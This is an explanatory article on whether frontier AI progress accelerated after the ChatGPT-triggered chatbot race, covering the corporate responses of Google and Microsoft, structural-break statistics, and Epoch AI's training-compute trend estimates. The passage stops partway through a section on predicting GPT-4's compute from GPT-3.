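# Did frontier AI progress speed up after the chatbot race began in late 2022?

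## The 2022 chatbot race and what counts as a change in trend

The chatbot race is the open commercial competition among developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many people believe that it made AI advance faster. This belief assumes both that progress among frontier models, the most capable or most heavily trained of their time, sped up after 2022 and that competition caused the speedup. The two claims need different evidence, because progress could have sped up for other reasons, and companies could have competed fiercely without changing its pace. Researchers have measured AI progress in several ways, including the computation used to train models, the money companies spend and models' test scores, and these measures may not all have moved together.

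### From ChatGPT to Google DeepMind

OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free research preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "early demo of what's possible", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had adapted ChatGPT from an existing model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT nevertheless had 100 million users after two months, according to Kahn (2023) in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*.

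Google had comparable technology but had not released it. Its researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA. According to Kahn, Google feared that releasing LaMDA would be irresponsible because of its false or disturbing answers, and it saw no obvious way to fit a chatbot into a business that relied on advertising. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had also recently presented a chatbot, Sparrow.

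In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". They had obtained a memo and an audio recording that showed the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirecting numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams in research and other departments to develop new AI products, with a May 2023 conference as the target. Pichai later denied declaring a code red but said he was asking teams to move with urgency. Whatever the response was called, the reassignments are direct evidence that a large company moved staff because of ChatGPT.

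On 23 January 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new investment by Microsoft in OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) called it "multiyear, multibillion dollar" and promised more specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research. Microsoft did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023), but by July Kahn put its total investment at $13 billion. Microsoft had begun funding OpenAI before the chatbot race, so the January deal was not necessarily a result of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI (2023) presented it as an extension of investments made in 2019 and 2021, and Microsoft had announced its first very large supercomputer for the partnership in 2020.

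Google responded publicly two weeks later, on 6 February, when Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard was a chatbot that ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and Google at first opened it only to trusted testers. A screenshot in the announcement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported it. Around the same time, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology.

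OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before the announcement, so the underlying model existed before ChatGPT's release, although to people who first encountered the technology in December the improvement seemed to have taken three and a half months.

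On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, the Brain team and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest effort not to fall behind. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, promised that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told employees that they needed to work "with greater speed". The executives made these statements to explain a reorganisation to staff and the public, so the statements are good evidence of what Google intended but weak evidence of how fast its models then improved.

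The rivalry was still going three years later. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that in December 2025 Altman issued a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini 3 and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans to free resources for ChatGPT.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Developers build one in two broad stages, and the difference between them matters when dating any speed-up.

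In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but if a user asks it a question, it may well continue the text in a way the user did not want.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. ChatGPT's scores came indirectly from people. OpenAI said that human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score new replies automatically, and tuned the chatbot against those scores in several rounds. This made the model much easier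 to use but not more able. OpenAI found that human feedback did not improve GPT-4's exam results, and lowered them unless the company actively prevented this. The model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining.

Developers use reinforcement learning for a different purpose in reasoning models, which they train to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the answers without human rankings. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. Developers have since adopted the method for all major general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. This use of reinforcement learning does raise ability, at least on problems with checkable answers. From 2024, developers therefore had a second way to improve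 a model besides pretraining a bigger one, and test scores could rise faster even if pretraining kept growing at the same rate.

### Doubling times and growth factors

Many of the quantities in question grow exponentially, which means they multiply by roughly the same number, called the growth factor, each year. With a growth factor of 4, a quantity goes from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64 in three years. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, so the latest year always looks like the year when growth took off, even if the growth factor hasn't changed. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount (usually ten), so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

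A doubling time is another way to state the same rate. If *g* is the growth factor per year and *d* is the doubling time in months, then *g* = 2^(12/*d*), or equivalently *d* = 12/log₂(*g*). A quantity that grows 4x a year doubles twice in twelve months, so its doubling time is six months. Some researchers prefer to use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year; 4x a year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude per year.

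The worked case is close to a real one. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, covered 123 milestone AI systems and reported that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had doubled about every six months since 2010. Pichai gave the same doubling time for the largest AI computations in the post that announced Bard. Growth of around 4x a year was already normal when the race began, so only faster growth would count as acceleration.

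That baseline depends on which models are counted. For the largest systems, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about ten months, or 2.3x a year, but they had only 16 such systems and thought the slower pace might be noise. Earlier studies they review used smaller samples and reached much more extreme figures: a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 (more than 11x a year), and a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020 (less than 1.5x a year). Almost any later period would look like a dramatic slowdown compared with the first figure and a dramatic acceleration compared with the second.

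### Level shifts, slope changes and temporary bursts

A break is a date at which a trend changes its level, its slope or both. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and reaches 4 in year 2, when something happens that might change the trend. The table shows the old trend, had it continued, beside three paths the quantity might follow instead.

| Year | Old trend | Level shift | Slope change | Temporary burst |
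|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 256 |

In a level shift, the quantity jumps once, here to four times the old trend, then goes back to doubling every year, so it stays at four times the old trend. In a slope change, growth rises from 2x to 4x a year and stays there, so the quantity is twice the old trend in year 3, then four, eight and sixteen times in the following years. A temporary burst starts the same way, but growth drops back to 2x a year after two years, and the quantity stays at four times the old trend.

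The gap that matters is this ratio to the old trend, which is the vertical distance between two lines on a logarithmic axis. Plain differences are misleading because they grow even when the growth rate hasn't changed. After the level shift, the difference from the old trend grows from 24 in year 3 to 192 in year 6 only because everything is doubling. Only the lasting slope change makes the ratio keep growing. The lead can also be measured in time. With either the level shift or the burst, the value reaches 64 in year 4, two years earlier than on the old trend, and every later milestone also comes two years early. After the slope change, the lead is four years by year 6 and grows by another year every year.

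All three columns show 64 in year 4, four times the old trend. An observer comparing only that value with the trend could not tell which kind of break had produced it. If the data were clean, the year 3 figure would help to identify the level shift. The slope change and the burst are identical through year 4, so no statistical method can distinguish them before year 5. Real series are also noisy and short, so formal tests for breaks need some care.

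Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, draw the same distinctions for medical data and also treat a temporary slope change that leaves a higher or lower level behind as a separate case. AI has had more than one kind of break before. Sevilla and colleagues found a slope change around 2010, when the doubling time of training compute fell from roughly 20 months to roughly six. They also found something close to a level shift in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time, which stayed on the earlier trend. But they were not confident that the large systems formed a separate group.

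### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that progress after 2022 continued on its earlier trend. This is compatible with many people sincerely believing that it sped up. Steady exponential growth brings bigger absolute steps every year, and ChatGPT gave the public access to a kind of system that Google had built but not released. GPT-4 then came out a few months after ChatGPT, whose underlying model had finished training in early 2022, so the two releases were much closer together than the work on the two models.

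Under the race hypothesis, growth rose because companies were competing. If so, staffing, budgets and launch dates should change first, because executives can decide these quickly. The models themselves should change only after companies have had time to build data centres and finish training runs. A break in the trend of model quality in the first weeks of 2023 would be too early for the race to have caused it.

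Growth may also have risen for other reasons. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about other events that occur around the same time as the one under study. In their example, hospital admissions for acute heart trouble fell by 11% after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, but Italian hospitals had also been phasing in a new diagnostic test, which alone could have changed the count. For AI, the obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found a speed-up in three of four measures of ability, and separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best. Even this explanation combines several causes, because developers were also giving models more computation to use when answering in the same few months of 2024.

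Different series may support different hypotheses, and more than one hypothesis may be true of the same series. Competition may have brought reasoning models sooner, for example, in which case a technical cause would itself have a commercial cause. An unbroken trend would not rule out an effect from the race, because growth might otherwise have slowed. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which Lohn and Musser judged the growth of training compute unsustainable and thought a slowdown might already have begun. If they were right, a race that only kept growth on trend would still have had a large effect.

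The effect of the race is also different from the effect of ChatGPT. Goldman quotes Pichai as saying in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" if OpenAI had not done so first. Pichai has some reason to say this because his company lost the lead, but Google did already have LaMDA. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the start of the race forward by months, and most of whatever effect the race had on AI progress would have happened without it.

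## How to test for a break in a short data series

A lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend on a logarithmic axis. The obvious test is to fit both a straight line and a bent line to the same data and see whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. This is routine with hundreds of points, but series on frontier AI often have only ten or twenty on the relevant side of the break, so a bent line can fit much better by chance alone.

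### The two-segment model

The bent line has the equation

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c*·max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *y* is the measured quantity at time *t*, usually as a base-10 logarithm, and *a* is its fitted value at time zero. The slope before the break is *b*, and *T* is the date of the break. The last term is zero until *T* and then grows by *c* each year, so *c* is the change in slope. If *c* is zero, the line is straight, with no break. If training compute grows 4x a year before the break, *b* is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. A *c* of 0.3 would raise the slope to about 0.9, or about 8x a year.

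*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (Friedrich, Beutner and colleagues, 2019) uses the same equation to look for turning points in the amount of ethane in the air. The equation makes the two segments meet at *T*, which suits a gas whose concentration cannot jump overnight. An AI series can jump, because one company can train a model with ten times the usual compute. Allowing for a jump requires an extra term that is zero before *T* and constant after it. Without that term, a jump can look like a change of slope.

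### Dates chosen in advance and dates found by searching

Suppose a researcher suspects a break at a particular date for reasons that have nothing to do with the data. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this case in 1960. The researcher fits one line to all *n* points and adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, giving a total *S*. Then the researcher splits the data at the suspected date, fits a separate line to each part and gets two smaller totals, *S*₁ and *S*₂. The test statistic, as Zivot (2003) gives it in *Lectures on Structural Change*, is

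*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*)]

where *k* is the number of coefficients in each line, two for a straight one. The top measures how much the split improves the fit and the bottom measures the noise that remains. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so only a large *F* is evidence of a break. In the two-segment model with a known *T*, the only extra coefficient is *c*. The equivalent *F* then exceeds about 3.84 in only 5% of large samples if nothing has changed.

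That threshold is valid only if the date comes from outside the data. Someone who looks at a chart, picks the point where it seems to bend and then runs Chow's test has in effect tried every date and kept the best one. The open way to do this is to compute *F* for every date in a range and use the largest value, known as sup-*F*. The usual theory does not cover sup-*F*, because if there is no break then *T* has no meaning: when *c* is zero, every *T* gives the same line. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the thresholds it needs, and Andrews (2003) recomputed them in a correction to the same paper. These are the 5% thresholds when one coefficient may change:

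| Dates searched | 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| A single date, mid-sample | 3.79 |
| Middle 10% of the sample | 5.65 |
| Middle 30% | 6.97 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The small difference between 3.79 and 3.84 comes from simulation error. A researcher who searched the middle 70% of the sample but kept the single-date threshold would find a break roughly a third of the time in data that had none. The exact figures don't apply to a kink in a time trend, for which researchers usually simulate their own thresholds, but searching many dates calls for a stricter threshold there for the same reason.

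Searches for a break normally leave out the first and last 15% of the sample, since a line through a handful of points at the edge can have almost any slope. With evenly spaced data from January 2010 to May 2024, the standard search would stop at about March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, had the same difficulty with recent changes in output per worker and used a different test, which compares the latest errors with earlier ones. But an increase in scatter near the end of the sample can make that test positive even if the trend is unchanged.

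A long series may also have more than one break. A search for a single break will tend to find the one that improves the fit most, so a large slowdown in 2018 could easily hide a smaller speed-up in 2022. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) developed methods for estimating how many breaks there are and when they happened. But each extra break leaves fewer points per segment, so these methods suit long series better than short ones.

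### Penalties, resampling and later data

Many analyses of AI trends use an information criterion instead of an *F* test. The two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a line fitted by least squares, leaving out constants,

AIC = *n*·ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n*·ln(*S*/*n*) + *k*·ln(*n*)

where *S* is again the total squared error and *k* now counts all the model's coefficients. A lower score is better. A bend lowers the first term by fitting the data more closely and raises the second by adding coefficients, so the bent line wins only if the closer fit outweighs the penalty. BIC has the heavier penalty once there are eight or more points.

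The AIC and BIC penalties are both fairly light in a short series. Epoch AI had only 17 record-setting models when it tested for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. With 17 points, if the true trend is straight, the scatter is random and the researcher fixes the break date in advance, AIC will still favour the bent line about one time in five and BIC about one time in eight. A lower score for the bent line is therefore weaker evidence of a break than it may seem, and the size of the difference matters.

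A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate depends on which points happened to be in the sample. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so that some AI models appear more than once and others not at all, then repeats the fit. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the middle 90% of the estimates make up the 90% interval. The interval for the break date is often very wide. At their station in Lauder, New Zealand, Friedrich and colleagues had 2,550 daily measurements over 22 years, and the interval for the break date ran from 1996 to 2008. At a station in the Swiss Alps, with a similar number of measurements, the interval spanned less than a year and a half. Small breaks are especially hard to date. According to *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018), the usual least-squares estimate performs poorly for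 them and depends on how much of the sample the researcher trims from the ends. An estimated break date of November 2022, with an interval of several years on either side, is very little evidence about whether ChatGPT played a role.

A flexible curve can follow the noise in the data used to fit it, and testing it on later data guards against this. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how well each one predicted the following months. It then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It also checked whether removing a single observation changed which curve performed best. When there are few points after a break, such tests favor a straight line over a bent one, because the bent line has to estimate its new slope from those points. A tie soon after a suspected break is therefore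 not much evidence against one.

Repeating a test as new observations arrive is also different from predicting those observations. Van Norden ran the same test on every quarterly release of the Canadian figures from 1990 to 2009, and found that apparent breaks tended to disappear abruptly as new data came in. For example, there was strong evidence of a change in early 1999 until the May 2002 revision of the national accounts eliminated it.

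### How much a short window can reveal

How large would a change after 2022 have to be for anyone to see it? Suppose a series has *n* evenly spaced points over *L* years, and the points scatter around the true line with standard deviation *s*. Evenly spaced dates have a standard deviation of *L*/√12, and the standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter divided by √*n* times the standard deviation of the dates:

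standard error ≈ *s*·√12 / (*L*·√*n*)

A year and a half of data might include ten models with a scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude, meaning a typical model is within a factor of 2.5 of the trend. The standard error of the growth rate is then 0.4 × 3.46 / (1.5 × 3.16), or about 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, which is 0.48 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. If the estimated growth is 4x a year, the interval runs from about 1.3x to 12x.

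Estimates from real data are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That range includes both a sharp slowdown and a very large acceleration.

Now suppose that growth did double from 4x to 8x a year, and that the old rate is known exactly. With a standard error of 0.29, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the change less than one time in five. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, growth would have to rise from 4x to about 26x a year. More time helps most. If models arrived at the same pace for three years instead of a year and a half, there would be 20 points, the standard error would fall to about 0.10, and the test would detect a doubling about four times in five. In Van Norden's simulations for productivity, where growth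 had averaged 1.4% a year, a lasting change of half that size had only about an even chance of being detected within five years.

The same ten points give a more precise estimate of the change in slope if a long earlier record fixes the old line accurately and the new segment has to start from that line at a known date. The standard error then falls from 0.29 to 0.15, and the chance of detecting a doubling rises from under one in five to slightly better than even. This extra power depends entirely on the assumption that the series did not jump at the break. If compute doubled once at the break and then kept growing at 4x a year, the two-segment model fitted to the next year and a half would wrongly estimate growth at 8x a year.

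### Choices that can create or hide a break

These tests assume that the researcher has already decided which models belong in the series, and there are several reasonable rules for choosing frontier models. A running maximum keeps only models that beat every earlier one. A top-*N* rule keeps any model that was among the *N* largest when it appeared, which leaves more points and makes the trend less dependent on any one of them. Epoch AI used to define large models as those well above the average of a two-year window, and later changed to a top-10 rule. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gave compute growth of 3.7x a year and the new one 5.3x. Comparing an old estimate for the years before 2022 with a new estimate for the years after could therefore show an acceleration that came only from the change of rule. The choice of *N* mattered much less, with growth between 5.1x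 and 5.5x a year for every value from 5 to 20.

A running maximum also depends on the number of models. The best of 40 random draws is usually higher than the best of ten. With a scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude, going from ten models a year to 40 would raise the expected yearly best by a factor of about 1.8, even if the typical model improved no faster than before. The chatbot race brought in new developers, so this effect could be mistaken for faster progress. But it is a level shift, and it can't keep growth high unless the number of models keeps rising.

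More frequent releases can also make progress appear to speed up. The public record doesn't change between releases, even if developers keep improving their unreleased models. If releases are a year apart, the record is on average six months behind. If they then become quarterly, the average delay drops to six weeks. With an underlying trend of 4x a year, the record catches up by a factor of about 1.7, even though the pace of development hasn't changed. Epoch AI dealt with this in one version of its 2026 analysis by drawing straight lines between successive records instead of carrying each one forward unchanged.

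Successive records are also not independent, because each has to be higher than the last and a developer may release several models built on the same base. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten points contain about as much information as three or four independent ones, and the factor of three in the power calculation becomes nearly seven. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when a series is persistent or its scatter changes over time. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each error at its own date and multiplies it by a random number, so that noisy periods stay noisy. Friedrich and colleagues used a version that also preserves the dependence between neighbours. An ordinary bootstrap, which reshuffles the points as if they were unrelated, tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

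The start date matters because the earlier years set the baseline for normal growth. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, so a straight line fitted from 2000 is too shallow for the years just before ChatGPT and makes almost any later growth look fast. Some choices of start date make little difference. When Epoch AI broke the growth of training compute down into chip speed, number of chips and training time, it got highly similar results for series starting in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

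One or two unusual models can affect the estimated trend as much as several years of data. Epoch AI estimates that compute at the frontier has grown 3.3x a year since 2018 with two versions of AlphaGo in the data, and 4.2x a year without them. There is a good case for leaving them out, since most of their compute went into simulating games. But a researcher should decide whether to do so before seeing how it changes the trend, and should report both results.

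The choice of vertical scale can create an apparent break. On a linear axis, a bent line fits even steady exponential growth better than a straight one does. Plotting compute or spending on a log scale removes that problem. Test scores are harder to handle because a percentage can't go above 100 and usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. An index such as the ECI has no such ceiling, but its units come from a statistical model, so the straightness of its trend depends partly on the model's design. Even on the right scale, growth may speed up gradually. A bent line will then fit better than a straight one even if nothing changed on a particular date, so the comparison should also include smooth curves.

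Finally, some of the most important values are guesses. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is one of the first large models after ChatGPT, and a slope fitted to the new period is most sensitive to values near the ends of that period. For several later models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. This is sensible when nothing better exists, but it assumes that the relation between compute and scores has stayed the same. If developers learned to get higher scores from the same compute, the database would show growth in compute that never happened.

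### What a convincing test for late 2022 would need

The break date to test should come from outside the series. Strictly, it is too late to choose a date before seeing the data, but ChatGPT's release is a public event that nobody picked from a chart of training compute. The release date suits series on budgets and staffing. For finished models, the break date should be later by the time it takes to turn an investment decision into a model. If that delay is uncertain, the next best option is to search a narrow window of dates. Searching only the middle 10% of the sample lowers the threshold in Andrews's table to 5.65, from 8.68 for the usual search. Testing several series calls for similar caution, because a researcher who tests eight unrelated series at the 5% level has about a one in three chance of finding at least one break where none exists.

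The baseline should cover several years before 2022 under a single selection rule, and the statistical model should include any earlier breaks. For one of its four ability measures, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, and it warned that finding no break in that measure meant little. The result should also hold with a different *N* in a top-*N* rule, with one outlier removed, with a jump term, with a smooth curve, and with high and low guesses for the undisclosed values. If the break appears under a running maximum but disappears under a top-10 rule, the choice of rule is the most likely explanation for it.

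Even a test that met all these conditions could use only a short period of data. Three years of data after ChatGPT's release would usually be enough to detect a lasting doubling of the growth factor in a reasonably clean series. But OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT, and any change in ability after that may be due to reasoning models. With twelve models between the two releases and the same scatter as before, a comparison of slopes would detect such a doubling only about one time in four.

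## Computing power used in the largest training runs

Training compute suits these tests better than most measures of AI progress, because Epoch AI has estimates for hundreds of models going back to 2010. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications performed during training. The count normally covers only the final training run, since developers rarely report the experiments that led up to it.

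### Estimating the compute behind a model

The quickest method for a language model needs two numbers, the parameters *N* and the tokens *D*. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training compute is then roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, according to *scaling laws as governance clocks*, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, by this estimate. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.1 × 10²³.

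The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the percentage of a chip's top speed that it reaches during training. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.5 × 10²⁵.

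Utilisation is often a guess. Sevilla and colleagues frequently assumed 10%, and when a paper didn't name the chip, they sometimes guessed it from the year of publication. If the true utilisation was 40%, an estimate that assumed 10% is four times too low. If every estimate is four times too low, the line on a logarithmic chart sits lower but has the same slope. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time, for instance because engineers have learned to keep their chips busier. This effect seems small, though Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models. Among these, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year.

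Both methods need information that the leading companies mostly do not disclose. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch's indirect estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of 30. At 4x a year, that is about two and a half years of growth. Many estimates are more accurate, including the one for GPT-4. One bad estimate hardly matters among hundreds of models, but it can decide the answer to a question about the two or three largest.

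### Growth from 2010 to May 2024

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 study with far more data. It had 333 estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. A model was notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a well-known benchmark, had historical importance or ran in a widely used product. These were the main results:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
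| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

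The intervals are at the 90% level, though Epoch labels the last one 80% in its summary.

Growth since February 2022 was almost the same as the long-run rate. Epoch took this as a sign that the trend had held, but the interval is too wide to establish that. The period also begins nine months before ChatGPT came out and includes models such as GPT-4 that were trained before the race started.

Epoch also compared four curves over the full period: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a bent line, a line with both a jump and a change of slope, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. The break could fall anywhere that left at least ten models on each side. For all notable models, the straight line had the lowest BIC, at 1,351.9, compared with 1,354.5 for the hyperbola, 1,358.1 for the bent line and 1,361.3 for the line with a jump.

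This ranking was not stable when Epoch resampled the models. The bent line beat the straight one in 42% of samples, and the line with a jump did so in 46%. The best-fitting date for either break was December 2018, but the intervals ran from 2013 to 2023. Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. If there was one, the fits do not show that it began in late 2022.

### The slowdown among the largest models

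Many notable models are small, so their average growth is a poor guide to the frontier. For the ten largest models at any time, the evidence of a break is much stronger, but growth slowed, and the change came around 2018. The size of the slowdown depends on two versions of AlphaGo, called Master and Zero, and on whether the fitted curve may jump:

| Curve | Recent growth, with AlphaGo | BIC, with AlphaGo | Recent growth, without | BIC, without |
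|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.3x | 239.3 | 5.3x | 222.4 |
| Bent line | 3.3x | 201.4 | 4.2x | 201.5 |
| Jump and change of slope | 4.4x | 195.1 | 4.8x | 203.2 |

BIC scores are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different data.

Both programs date from October 2017, just before the estimated break, and the 2024 data list them with far more computing power than other models from around that time. They pull up the end of the first segment, which makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Leaving them out cuts the bent line's advantage over the straight line from 38 points to 21. It also makes the bent line the best fit of the three curves, whereas the line with a jump fits best when they are included. Even so, the bent line and the line with a jump both fit better than the straight line in essentially all the resampled data.

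Epoch AI's later list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives much lower figures for the two programs: 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Master and 6.5 × 10²⁰ for Zero. Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10²¹, about ten times as much as Zero, so neither program would now count as an outlier. The most likely explanation is that the new figures leave out the simulated games that supplied the training data. The two original figures, which Epoch has since revised, changed the recent growth rate in the bent-line fit by almost a whole unit.

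The number of models in the top-*N* rule matters less. For every *N* from 5 to 20, a line with a jump fit the data better than a straight line. Sevilla and colleagues' figure of 2.3x a year for large systems before the race is based on Epoch's older rule for large models, which gives slower growth on the same data. That figure is therefore a poor baseline for the later 4x or 5x.

The slowdown does not depend on the top-ten rule. Epoch AI cites a 2023 analysis by Lohn, who kept only models that came within 10% of the previous compute record and found that growth slowed after about 2017. Epoch suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly on clusters they already had, but that beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

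Because of the slowdown, the right baseline for testing the race hypothesis is the frontier's growth rate after 2018, around 4x a year, rather than the faster rate since 2010. Each of Epoch's curves also allowed only one change in growth rate, so a curve that captures the slowdown may miss a smaller change after 2022.

### Language models and the break at November 2022

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, much faster than for other models. Epoch attributes much of this growth to catching up, because language models started small and reached the frontier of AI as a whole around 2020. For the ten largest language models, the best-fitting bent line shows growth slowing in June 2020, soon after GPT-3's release, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the bend was 5.0x a year. If the line is allowed to jump as well as bend, the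 estimate of recent growth is 6.7x a year, but the BIC scores of the two fits differ by less than a point.

For all notable language models, Epoch's best fit with a jump placed it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, with growth of 71x a year afterwards. But this fit had a worse BIC than the straight line, at 694.8 against 682.7 (lower is better).

The BIC penalty explains most of that difference. Epoch's statistics imply that the series had about 170 models, so each extra coefficient added ln(170), or about 5.1 points, to the penalty. Epoch appears to have counted four extra coefficients for the line with a jump, for a total of 20.6 points. The closer fit offset only about 8.5 of those points, leaving the line with a jump 12.1 points worse. Counting only three extra coefficients (a new level, a new slope and the break date) would still have left it about seven points worse.

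The straight line also did better in other checks. Epoch divided the models into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. The average squared error was 2.96 for the straight line and 3.22 for the line with a jump. The line with a jump did better in only 35% of resampled datasets. The interval for its break date ran from January 2018 to November 2023, and the interval for the growth rate after the break ran from 3.9x to 9,773x a year.

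Compute at the frontier also grew far more slowly than 71x a year. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest model of the following nine months, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 2.4 times as much. The steep slope more likely comes from a change in which kinds of models are included. A recent paper has had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so new models probably qualify as notable mainly through benchmark records or heavy use, which favours large commercial systems. If small models drop out of the recent data, the average rises even when nobody trains a larger model.

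Even a real break in November 2022 would have come too early for the race to have caused it.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

In a simpler check that doesn't use break dates, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, the largest model at the beginning of the decade, and estimated how large the largest model would have been by 2023 if compute had grown 4x or 5x a year.

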